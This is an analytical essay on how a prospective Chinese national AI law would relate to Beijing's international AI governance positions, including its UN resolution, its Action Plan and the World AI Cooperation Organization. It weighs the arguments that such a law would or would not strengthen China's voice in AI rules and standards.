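# How a Chinese national AI law would relate to Beijing's international AI governance positions

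## China's international AI positions and the state of its national AI law

China has no general statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Its ministries regulate particular uses of AI, a few provisions in broader laws address it, and officials have spoken since 2023 of a future national AI law. Beijing has set out how it thinks the world should govern AI, mainly in three documents: the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a United Nations (UN) General Assembly resolution of July 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. How would a national AI law relate to those positions, and would it give China a stronger voice in international AI rules and standards, as some supporters of the law argue?

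No official draft of the law has appeared, so its content can only be inferred from legislative plans, the rules already in force and unofficial drafts by Chinese academics.

### What China has asked of the world

President Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative) on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The official English version is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The 2023 Initiative is one government's policy statement. No other state signed it, and its eleven points follow the words "we would like to suggest", so it creates no legal duty for China or anyone else.

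Several of the eleven points recur in everything Beijing has since published on AI governance. The ministry says all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It says governments should test and assess AI by level of risk and manage it in tiers, with stricter controls for higher risks. Developing countries should have more say, and richer ones should help them close the gap. The ministry supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI, and it wants norms and standards based on broad consensus. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. That phrase fits American export controls on advanced chips, though the ministry names no country.

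The English version of China's Global AI Governance Initiative says that companies supplying AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". The Chinese original, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, includes a clause missing from the English, which says that suppliers should accept those countries' legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖). Under the Chinese wording, a Chinese company serving users in Kenya is subject to Kenyan law, and a foreign company serving users in China is subject to Chinese law.

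In the sixth point, the one that bears directly on legislation, the ministry writes that "we" should "gradually establish and improve relevant laws, regulations and rules" and protect personal privacy and data security in the development and use of AI. Only governments can make laws, so this reads most naturally as a request to states. The request is loose, because the ministry set no deadline and the plural "laws, regulations and rules" leaves each country free to choose its instruments. A government with a data protection statute and a handful of ministry rules on AI, as China had by October 2023, could fairly claim to be doing what the ministry asks.

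The second document has a different standing because other countries agreed to it. China proposed *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) (the 2024 UN resolution), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. More than 140 countries sponsored it and the United States supported it, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, in which the Assembly "encourages" and "calls upon" states to act without obliging them to do so. The resolution's weight is political and comes from the lack of any vote against it.

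Capacity-building here means helping other countries, mainly developing ones, gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. The Assembly lists the means: training courses, policy exchanges, joint laboratories, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". The resolution does not cover military AI. It calls for member states to have equal opportunities to design and use AI, which is close to the equal rights in the 2023 Initiative. Other themes of Beijing's are absent. The resolution does not use the word "sovereignty" or address graded risk management or technical standards, and it gives human rights much more space than China's own text does. The operative paragraph on the UN's "central and coordinating role" applies that role to international development cooperation, which is a narrower field than AI governance. Such trimming was probably necessary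 for Washington and Beijing to support the same draft.

The resolution does not mention national legislation, and the only law it refers to is international law. The Assembly encourages states to include AI and capacity-building in their "national development plans and strategies", and developing countries to use UN help in preparing "national digital and artificial intelligence strategies". A strategy is a policy paper, which a cabinet can adopt without its parliament.

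The third document is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) (the 2025 Action Plan), of 26 July 2025. The ministry names as its publisher the World AI Conference, held that month in Shanghai, together with the high-level meeting that accompanied it. Like the 2023 Initiative it is an appeal, "calling on all parties" to act, and no state has to sign or ratify it. Its thirteen points are more practical than the principles of 2023, and three of them develop earlier positions in ways that matter for a future law:

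- **Standards.** The plan supports dialogue among national standards bodies and a role for three international ones: the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.
- **Risk.** The "categorized and tiered" approach returns, now with a system for testing AI risks, and with traceability management, meaning ways to track an AI service and its output back to a source.
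- **Capacity-building.** Leading AI countries should build, among other things, "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which would let one country accept the results of another's safety tests.

The plan now treats the UN as "the main channel" and backs two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. It includes respect for national sovereignty among its basic principles, but has no counterpart to the duty, clearly stated in 2023, of suppliers to obey host-country law.

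None of the plan's thirteen points calls for national AI laws. The closest wording, in a point about innovation, is "strengthen policy and regulatory coordination". The plan also calls for strict enforcement of data and privacy protection and for the use of data "compliant with rules and regulations". This wording presupposes that countries have such rules but does not specify their form.

Beijing has continued to issue such documents. According to LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, released a plan for AI cooperation on 17 July 2026 with eight initiatives. One is the joint development of rules and standards.

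Only one of the three main texts contains a call for states to make law, and China could meet it without a general AI statute. Beijing would therefore not break an international promise by leaving the statute unwritten. A national AI law could strengthen China's position abroad only through its contents and how other governments receive it.

### How China regulates AI without a general law

In Chinese law, statutes rank just below the constitution. The National People's Congress (NPC) or its permanent body, the Standing Committee, passes them, and the Standing Committee handles most of them. The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below statutes, and the rules of individual ministries and agencies rank below those regulations. A lower text may not contradict a higher one. Under China's Legislation Law, a ministry's rules also cannot reduce the rights of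 citizens or companies, or add to their duties, without a basis in a statute or an act of the State Council.

China's AI-specific requirements are mostly at the lowest of these levels. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the main ones jointly with other ministries. Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a user sees next, took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar generated media, followed in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI services in August 2023. Together, these sector rules created the tools of Chinese AI regulation, including the filing of algorithms with the regulator and safety assessments of certain services.

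Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described how China's laws and rules on AI fit together in a Legal Daily interview that a state news portal republished (李, 2026, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*). The Civil Code and the Criminal Law provide the general framework. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law deal more closely with data and security, and ministry rules address new problems as they arise. Zhi calls this method "small, fast and agile" lawmaking (小快灵). He considers it a strength because industries use AI so differently that one broad law might be too general.

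Zhi also sees its limits, and thinks that over the next three to five years China should raise algorithm filing, transparency requirements and safety assessment from ministry rules to a higher legal level, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. Zhi identifies gaps in the circulation of data, the fit between AI and intellectual property law, and the division of liability among developers, providers and users. A ministry could hardly settle liability alone, because it involves private rights that the Civil Code governs. Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, told the same newspaper that a national law should concentrate on the top-level framework, including who has the power to decide which questions and by what procedure.

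One national statute, the Cybersecurity Law, already addresses AI. In October 2025 Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, presented a draft amendment with AI provisions that addressed basic research and the development of key technologies (Cao, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*, 2025). The Standing Committee passed the revision that month. Zhi regards the new provisions as a firm legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. But Zhao Leji, the legislature's chairman, left AI out of his summary of the revision when he reviewed the year's lawmaking in March 2026. The summary covered legal accountability, data security and personal information (Zhao, *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, 2026).

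### The national law since 2023

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish an annual legislative plan. The State Council lists the bills it intends to submit to the Standing Committee, which lists the bills it intends to consider. Both plans separate bills firmly scheduled for the year from preparatory projects, which officials work on but might not submit.

China's State Council (2023) released its legislative plan for 2023 on 6 June. Two days later, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the draft would reach the Standing Committee within the year. The plan's annex, China's State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), supports a weaker claim. It lists 17 bills "to be submitted", each with a drafting ministry, and puts the draft AI law in the next group, "preparing to submit", among 34 projects with no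 drafters named.

Of the other 33 bills in the preparatory group in 2023, one on national development plans moved to the firm list in 2025, went through three rounds of deliberation in the Standing Committee and had passed by the spring of 2026. Another, the Telecommunications Law, was still a preparatory project in 2026. A place in the group therefore did not guarantee quick progress, since a bill can wait there for three years or much longer.

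The Standing Committee showed less interest from the start. NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the Chinese legislature, translated the committee's five-year plan in September 2023. The plan lists 130 projects for the term ending in 2028, and an AI law is not among them. It mentions AI only in a catch-all sentence that allows the Standing Committee to schedule any legislation that the Party leadership's decisions may require, in fields that include "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". These plans are guidelines that the Standing Committee can adjust, as NPC Observer points out, so leaving the law out in 2023 did not rule it out before 2028.

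In May 2024 the State Council again put the draft AI law among its preparatory projects, according to Geopolitechs (2024). The following year's plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (State Council, 2025), lists 16 firm bills and 25 preparatory ones, none of which is an AI law. The only remaining mention is a short sentence in a paragraph on science, education and culture, 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 ("advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI"). "Legislative work" can mean a statute, but it can equally mean more rules or amendments, and the Standing Committee did amend the Cybersecurity Law that autumn. The plan does not explain the change.

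In its March 2025 work report, the legislature promised to intensify research on legislation in AI and other emerging fields, China Daily reported. Members of the NPC kept proposing an AI law, but the committees that answer such proposals had no meaningful update, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. In March 2026 Zhao again promised to "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence". Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, spoke of accelerating that research, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

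Stronger language came on 11 May 2026, when both bodies published their annual plans. The State Council's plan says that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated" (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法), as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The words "accelerate" (加快) and "comprehensive" (综合性) were not in the 2025 line, and the second points to a general law more clearly than anything in the previous year's plan. The State Council also wants better legislation on what it calls the common elements of AI, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on key areas of application. However, all of this is in the preface, and the project lists that follow, with 14 firm bills and 28 preparatory ones, again include no AI law.

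The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) schedules 34 bills, 15 carried over and 19 new, but none is an AI law. AI appears at the end of the preparatory list, after 22 individually named laws, in a series of subject areas that also includes taxation and online abuse. For "legislative projects" in these areas, the parties concerned are to press ahead with research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule deliberation as circumstances warrant (由有关方面抓紧开展调研和起草工作，视情安排审议). Drafting goes a step beyond the "research" that Zhao had promised in March, but the plan sets no date for deliberation and does not name the drafters. *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), the summary of the two plans that the state news agency Xinhua published that day, does not mention AI.

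Officials described the task in different ways. Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, told a press conference in May that the government would speed up research on comprehensive AI legislation and move it forward, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. In April, an official in the Legislative Affairs Commission's research office had set out personal views in a journal article. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) found both new priorities and continuity with earlier thinking in that article. Zhi, asked in July when a general law would be appropriate, said lawmakers must first understand how the technology develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules work, but did not give a year.

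The latest official statement on the law itself came on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the National Development and Reform Commission, told a press conference that China would sum up its experience in governing AI and "accelerate foundational, comprehensive legislation on AI" (加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法). Wang said the aim is to build the "four beams and eight pillars", or main supports, of a legal system for AI. Caixin reported the remarks in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and added that China still had no unified national AI statute. "Foundational" (基础性) further strengthens the wording used in May and suggests a framework law, with sector rules and later legislation fitted beneath it. But the Commission plans the economy and does not control the legislature's agenda, and Caixin's report contains no timetable.

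Three days later the NPC Standing Committee closed its session in Beijing. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), it ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed the year before. It also adopted new laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and a revised Water Law, all of which were among the 34 bills scheduled for the year. The list of votes did not include an AI law.

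## The case that a national law would strengthen China's voice

In its strongest form, the argument is that a government with working AI rules at home has an advantage in drafting the international ones, which are still being written. It can point to its own law when it asks others to act, offer that law as a model, apply it to foreign companies that want access to its market, and carry out the treaties it signs. China has a large AI industry and a set of diplomatic proposals but no general AI law. By this reasoning, passing one would add to its *huayuquan* (话语权), usually translated as "discourse power", which means the ability to set the terms and rules that others adopt.

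### Who makes the claim

Academics come closest to saying outright that a national law would strengthen China's voice. In the July 2026 Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin of Peking University said China should build a complete, practical and mature framework of laws, regulations and governance. Dai called this an important basis for China's international credibility in AI (树立国际公信力的重要基础). Zhi Zhenfeng called on China to coordinate AI legislation with reform of the global governance system and to turn the 2023 Initiative into "practical measures" (务实举措), with national security as a precondition for cooperation abroad.

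Neither scholar said that China needs a single statute for this purpose. Dai's framework includes regulations and administration as well as statutes, and Zhi did not specify the practical measures. The argument also seems aimed mainly at readers in China. Two days after the interview, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) ran English excerpts that left out Dai's remark on credibility and did not name the 2023 Initiative.

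Officials have been vaguer. Jiang Yi, the spokesman of the National Development and Reform Commission, said at a press conference that China would speed up the AI law and strive to offer an AI governance plan with Chinese characteristics, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. The verb "offer" (提供) suggests an audience, but Jiang did not say whether it was foreign. The rest of his message concerned domestic policy. According to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026), which dates the remarks to 31 July, he linked the law to balancing development and safety so that AI would advance both quickly and steadily.

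China wanted to influence international AI rules before the current push for a law. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an academic study of China's role in AI governance, traces this ambition to a wider wish to move from following international norms to shaping them. AI looked like a promising area for this because its international institutions did not yet exist, whereas the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had been in place for decades. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, urged China to turn its "experience in artificial intelligence governance into international rules". Such experience can come from ministry rules as well as a statute.

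Shen Wei and Chenxu Anli (2025), legal scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, provide the theory for this case in *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动*. They argue that international and domestic AI law shape each other, because governments write internationally agreed principles into their own statutes and also carry their own rules into treaties and international organisations. In their account, international law had more influence while globalisation was advancing, but domestic law has more now that globalisation is in retreat, which is the period in which AI arrived.

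Shen and Chenxu's claim depends on the argument that a state with complete domestic rules on a subject, which have worked in practice, faces fewer political difficulties at home when it negotiates international rules, and so gains an advantage over other states. They therefore argue that China should "export" (输出) well-functioning domestic law through multilateral channels. They concede that China has not yet written the main points of the 2023 Initiative into its specific domestic rules, which weakens the fit between Chinese and international law. They suggest putting internationally shared principles in the general provisions of future AI legislation.

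But the domestic law they most admire is China's quickly written rules for particular uses, which they see as its comparative strength. The 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, went from public consultation to final text in about three months. Their theory supports having good domestic law, and a general statute is only one way to get it.

### Credibility

Governments tend to discount advice from a state that has not followed it. If the NPC Standing Committee wrote the 2023 Initiative's points on risk, testing and privacy into law, Chinese diplomats could cite obligations that already bind Chinese companies and public bodies.

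This argument holds only if the law actually constrains those it covers, including the state, and if foreign governments doubt China at least partly because it lacks such a law. The second condition is doubtful for Western governments. *Shaping AI's Future?* attributes China's limited room to act in AI governance to geopolitics and to the weight of liberal democratic values in the emerging institutions. For example, a law that left the security services free to continue state surveillance would do little to reassure a government that objects to it.

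Supporters can reply that Western governments are not the main audience. Many of the countries that sponsored the 2024 UN resolution are potential customers for Chinese AI. A ministry there deciding whether to buy a Chinese system may care less about China's form of government than about the supplier's legal obligations. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the law's provisions. Foreign buyers would benefit from safety testing required for every model a Chinese company released, but not from duties owed only to users in China.

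### A template for other legislatures

Legislatures borrow from each other, and a complete statute is easier to borrow from than a scattered set of rules. The model is the European Union (EU). In 2012 Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. Companies sometimes apply the rules worldwide because that is cheaper than running two systems, and other countries sometimes copy them into their own law. The EU's data protection regulation of 2016 is the standard example of copying. Shen Wei and Wu Bingxuan (2025), in *人工智能治理需要什么样的国际条约？*, credit it with prompting a series of laws elsewhere, including California's consumer privacy act.

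The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, was supposed to do the same for AI. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, like those that screen job applicants. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and most other systems face no new duties.

The best evidence that the Act influenced rules elsewhere is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. Shen and Chenxu find the Act's approach in the convention's duties to assess and reduce risk, and in its emphasis on human rights and democracy. Shen and Wu think the Council meant the convention to strengthen the Brussels effect, and note that it extended European standards to signatories outside the EU, such as Georgia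 and Israel.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The EU had not yet passed it during the treaty talks, which began in 2022 and lasted more than two years. If the treaty did draw on the Act, a published draft was enough to have influence, and a Chinese draft could have influence too.

But China would lack some of the EU's advantages. The EU's 27 members make up more than half of the Council of Europe, and no existing treaty body gives Beijing a similar majority of states that share its law. The EU's success was also limited. Shen and Chenxu call the convention a "weak treaty" (弱条约) because words such as "encourage" and "as appropriate" soften so many of its duties.

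Countries outside Europe have copied the EU's AI Act less than its supporters hoped. Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng examine why in the first issue of a journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). They discuss the phrase "Brussels Mirage", which the legal scholar Anna-Julia Saiger used in 2025 to argue that the Act was largely symbolic abroad. Japan passed a law to promote AI, while Singapore and India relied mainly on non-binding guidance. Yu and Shu write that most countries now practise "selective adoption", taking individual regulatory tools from the EU but not its overall framework. In the same issue, Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang similarly conclude that India and states in Africa and Southeast Asia choose and adapt AI norms to suit their own development needs.

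Timing is another difficulty. China's neighbours Kazakhstan and Vietnam already have AI laws, and their drafters had no general Chinese AI statute to borrow from.

Selective adoption is a problem for supporters of a Chinese law, because foreign legislatures that want only particular tools can already copy algorithm filing or safety assessment from China's sector rules. Supporters' best answer is that some useful provisions, such as those on liability, need a statute, so other countries will have no Chinese model of them to copy until China passes one. A general law would also put the main definitions, duties and powers in one place, which would help small countries with few specialist drafters.

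### Market reach

Under this mechanism, foreign companies follow Chinese rules so they can sell in China, then find it simpler to apply the same rules everywhere. The rules can therefore spread without any foreign government copying them.

Yu and Shu summarise Bradford's five conditions for this to happen. The market must be large, the regulator capable and the rules strict. The rules must cover something that cannot easily move to escape them, such as sales to consumers. Finally, companies must find it impossible or too expensive to keep separate versions of their products for different markets.

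Even the EU is struggling to meet these conditions for AI. The Act's bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, as planned. The core duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were many of the national authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay those duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. The European Parliament adopted its first-reading position on the changes in March 2026. By then, according to Yu and Shu, both the Parliament and the member states' Council had accepted a delay.

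Companies were part of the reason. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. European companies including Airbus and Siemens Energy asked for a two-year pause. Yu and Shu attribute the EU's weakness largely to its small AI industry. According to Stanford University figures they cite, American companies released about 73 percent of the leading large models and Chinese companies 15 percent, with the EU far behind.

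Chinese scholars draw different lessons from this. Shen and Chenxu treat the Act as proof that domestic law can lead international law, because its ideas entered a treaty. Yu and Shu look at how companies and governments behaved, and conclude that China does not need to "hastily push forward" a comprehensive law. They advise it to invest in technology and technical standards instead. Their evidence is more relevant to market reach, which depends on what companies do.

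China has a large market, and its regulators already run filing and assessment systems, but it is less certain that its rules would be strict. The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whereas Shen and Wu observe that AI companies in China face heavy fines only if they break data security or personal information rules. Jiang's talk of running fast and steadily does not suggest that the national law would be much harsher.

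The last condition is the hardest for China to meet. A foreign company can stay out of the Chinese market or build a separate version for it, and has good reason to when Chinese content rules differ from those elsewhere. It would apply Chinese rules to its users in Brazil or Germany only if a separate version were very expensive.

China's AI exports are a more promising way for a national law to strengthen the country's voice abroad. Chinese AI models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, Jiang said in the remarks TMTPost reported. If a national law required developers to test a model or document its training data before release, foreign users could receive a model already shaped by those requirements. Shen and Chenxu describe a related "diffusion first" strategy (扩散优先), in which Chinese technology reaches developing economies before detailed international rules exist.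 This argument is persuasive but limited, because anyone who downloads an open model can modify it, and a developer can remove features meant for the Chinese market before releasing a version abroad.

### A legal basis for treaties and standards

A national law would also help China carry out what it agrees to. Treaties bind states, but most AI systems belong to companies. Shen and Chenxu point out that the European convention, although addressed to governments, ultimately concerns relations between AI providers and the people their products affect, and that domestic law governs those relations. A government that signs such a treaty must be able to impose duties on companies at home, which China cannot do through ministry rules alone.

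The 2025 Action Plan, for example, proposes mutual recognition of safety assessments. To take part, China would need to decide which body may accept a foreign test result, what legal effect acceptance has, and who is liable if the approved system causes harm. A statute could settle all three questions, and foreign negotiators would then know how far they could rely on China's commitments.

For technical standards, Shen and Chenxu look to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages members to base their technical regulations on international standards. States could therefore agree on a voluntary AI standard and then make it binding through their own regulations. A national AI law that referred to such standards would give them legal force in China and give Chinese negotiators a stronger interest in their content. This approach has a gap, which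 the two scholars partly acknowledge. WTO law treats goods and services separately, a division that fits AI badly. The agreement on technical barriers applies to goods, but much AI reaches users as an online service.

Recent practice weakens the case that a country needs a general AI law before making international commitments on AI. The United States signed the European convention without a comprehensive federal AI law, and China ratified the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization without a general law. Supporters of such a law can fairly answer that these were easy cases, because the convention leaves its parties wide discretion and joining an organisation is simpler than regulating private companies to an agreed standard. A treaty that required every developer of advanced models to undergo testing, or gave people harmed by AI a right to compensation, would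 be much harder for China to implement through its current ministry rules. Even then, the NPC Standing Committee could pass a narrower statute for that treaty, or amend an existing one, as it did with the Cybersecurity Law in 2025.

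## The case that China's influence does not depend on a national law

While its national AI law has remained on preparatory lists, China has sought influence over AI rules by other means. Its experts lead projects in international standards bodies, its diplomats have founded an intergovernmental organisation, and its government runs workshops and AI centres with developing countries. If these channels work without a national AI law, and passing one would barely change them, the law matters less to China's influence than its supporters think.

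### Technical standards

A technical standard sets out agreed definitions, methods or requirements, such as how to test an AI system for errors. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Even voluntary standards shape markets, because engineers design products to meet them and buyers ask for them.

On 24 November 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 of these are foundational and cover subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and security. The other 49 are for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing, and 15 Chinese technical standards bodies worked on them.

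Legislatures have no part in making such standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards mainly through a joint committee, where each country has one national standards body and one vote. A national body usually proposes a new standard. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, agree to supply experts. The experts write a draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies vote on the result. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years.

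Companies can join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, as members alongside governments. Both submit proposals to study groups, which turn them into texts called "recommendations". Most technical texts pass quickly if no member raises a serious objection during a comment period. Texts with consequences for policy or regulation go to governments first, and a single government can stop them by opposing them at the final meeting.

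To do well in standards bodies, a country needs good engineers, companies willing to pay for their time, and partners who will vote for its proposals. China can supply all three without a national AI law. A law that made standards binding at home might help indirectly, but ministry rules can also refer to standards.

The figure of 78 measures China's effort better than its influence. Xinhua does not separate published standards from drafts. The country leading a project usually supplies the person who runs the drafting, but experts from other countries can rewrite much of the text, so a standard led by China may contain little that is distinctively Chinese. Companies may also ignore the published standard. Better measures of use would be how many regulators cite a standard, how many buyers write it into contracts and, where certification exists, how many companies obtain it.

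A standard's subject also matters. One on smart water management, which is among the regulator's priorities, would concern far fewer companies than one setting out a common method for assessing AI risk. The most ambitious item in the announcement is a guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data. China developed it with several other countries, and the regulator calls it the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. If other national bodies adopt it and their regulators use it, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than the total.

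### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's largest institutional project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, when he presented the 2025 Action Plan. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that the proposal contained little about how the body would work. That November, President Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. In June 2026 the government said it was speeding up preparations, according to China's international state broadcaster (CGTN, 2026).

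Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the ceremony. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended. Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no country had formally announced before then that it would join.

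The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's three main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

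These are tasks for the organisation, and neither summary mentions any duty for members to pass AI legislation, adopt particular standards or open their companies to inspection. On this evidence, a government can join without changing how it regulates AI, and China could found WAICO without a national AI law for the same reason.

According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), the first signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so they did not include the United States, Canada or Australia. Stan, citing Reuters, counts 12 countries from Asia and 10 from Africa, and names Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela from Latin America and Belarus, Russia and Serbia from Europe. None of these European countries belongs to the EU. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference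 that opened the next day, so many governments probably attended without signing.

Dominica then signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to the Beijing news portal Qianlong. By November WAICO had 38 founding members.

On 6 November the NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China was the first country to ratify it and would now work to make WAICO operational, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. In the remarks published by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, Guo did not say how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. A mid-November commentary in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, still described WAICO as in preparation.

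Russia followed on 18 November, when the state news service Vesti reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement. The decree instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the depositary, the state that collects such notices.

China's legislature approved an AI treaty before it had an AI bill to debate. WAICO, which China hosts, went from proposal to Chinese ratification in a little over 15 months, whereas the national AI law first appeared in the State Council's plans in June 2023 and still has no published draft. The comparison is somewhat unfair because founding an organisation is easier than passing a national law. But the lack of a law did not delay the treaty or deter the other signatories, including Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which already had AI laws.

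### Capacity-building in practice

Since the UN General Assembly adopted its 2024 resolution on capacity-building, China has set up several ways to carry it out. China and Zambia chair a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which has about eighty members, including countries and UN bodies, and holds seminars and other events. Basu writes that China has also run workshops to build technical and governance skills in developing countries.

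China has set up permanent institutions for some of this work. In January 2025 it opened an AI development and cooperation centre in Shanghai for BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. A second centre serves Laos, which later became a founding member of WAICO. Basu expects China to use WAICO to expand this network, which is meant to help partners build AI infrastructure and train specialists.

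On 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a plan for international AI cooperation that adds to these efforts. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan's eight areas include better data, access to computing power, open-source development, practical applications and training. The government encourages countries to build open-source AI communities together and promises more support to help developing countries build digital and AI capacity. The Commission also published ten case studies of China's AI cooperation abroad, the third such collection in three years.

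China has clearly created institutions and programmes for capacity-building, but it is unclear how much help has reached anyone. Basu describes centres, workshops and seminars but gives no figures for people trained or computing power supplied, and China Daily reports no budget or targets for the July plan. Seminars can also range from serious courses for regulators to a few hours of speeches.

A national AI law would not change most of this. Computing power, teachers and money come from budgets and companies, and Chinese technology companies had customers abroad long before China considered AI legislation. Through the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of the Belt and Road Initiative, China exported 5G networks and facial recognition systems to several continents. Buyers often chose Chinese suppliers because they were cheaper and quicker to install than Western ones, and the equipment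 gave China some control over the accompanying technical standards.

Training in AI governance is a partial exception. Chinese officials who teach foreign regulators would naturally use China's own system as their material, and they currently have to explain several statutes, ministry rules and the related filing procedures. One general law would be easier to teach, although a good textbook could provide some of the same benefit.

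### Why sector rules might come first

Another argument against hurrying is that China should regulate particular uses of AI first and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi Zhenfeng made this argument in the Legal Daily interview of July 2026. It follows the principle of legislating first where the need is urgent and the solution is mature (急用先行、成熟先立). He says this approach has dealt quickly with algorithms, generative AI and the misuse of facial recognition.

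Speed is one advantage, and precision is another. A rule for facial recognition, for example, can specify exactly when a shop may scan customers' faces. Zhi also values room to experiment. Court cases, local legislation and trial rules produce evidence that the drafters of a national law can use later.

Zhi's fellow interviewee Dai Xin added that China could regulate AI quickly because it already had tools from supervising social media, online games and e-commerce. Those tools would remain useful whether or not China passed a general law.

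Local governments are already running the experiments Zhi has in mind. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed rules to promote the AI industry in 2022, and at least eight more provinces and cities were working on their own by October 2026, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in the Xinhua news weekly 瞭望. The new drafts combine safety assessments, ethics reviews, algorithm filing and content labels that ministries had introduced separately.

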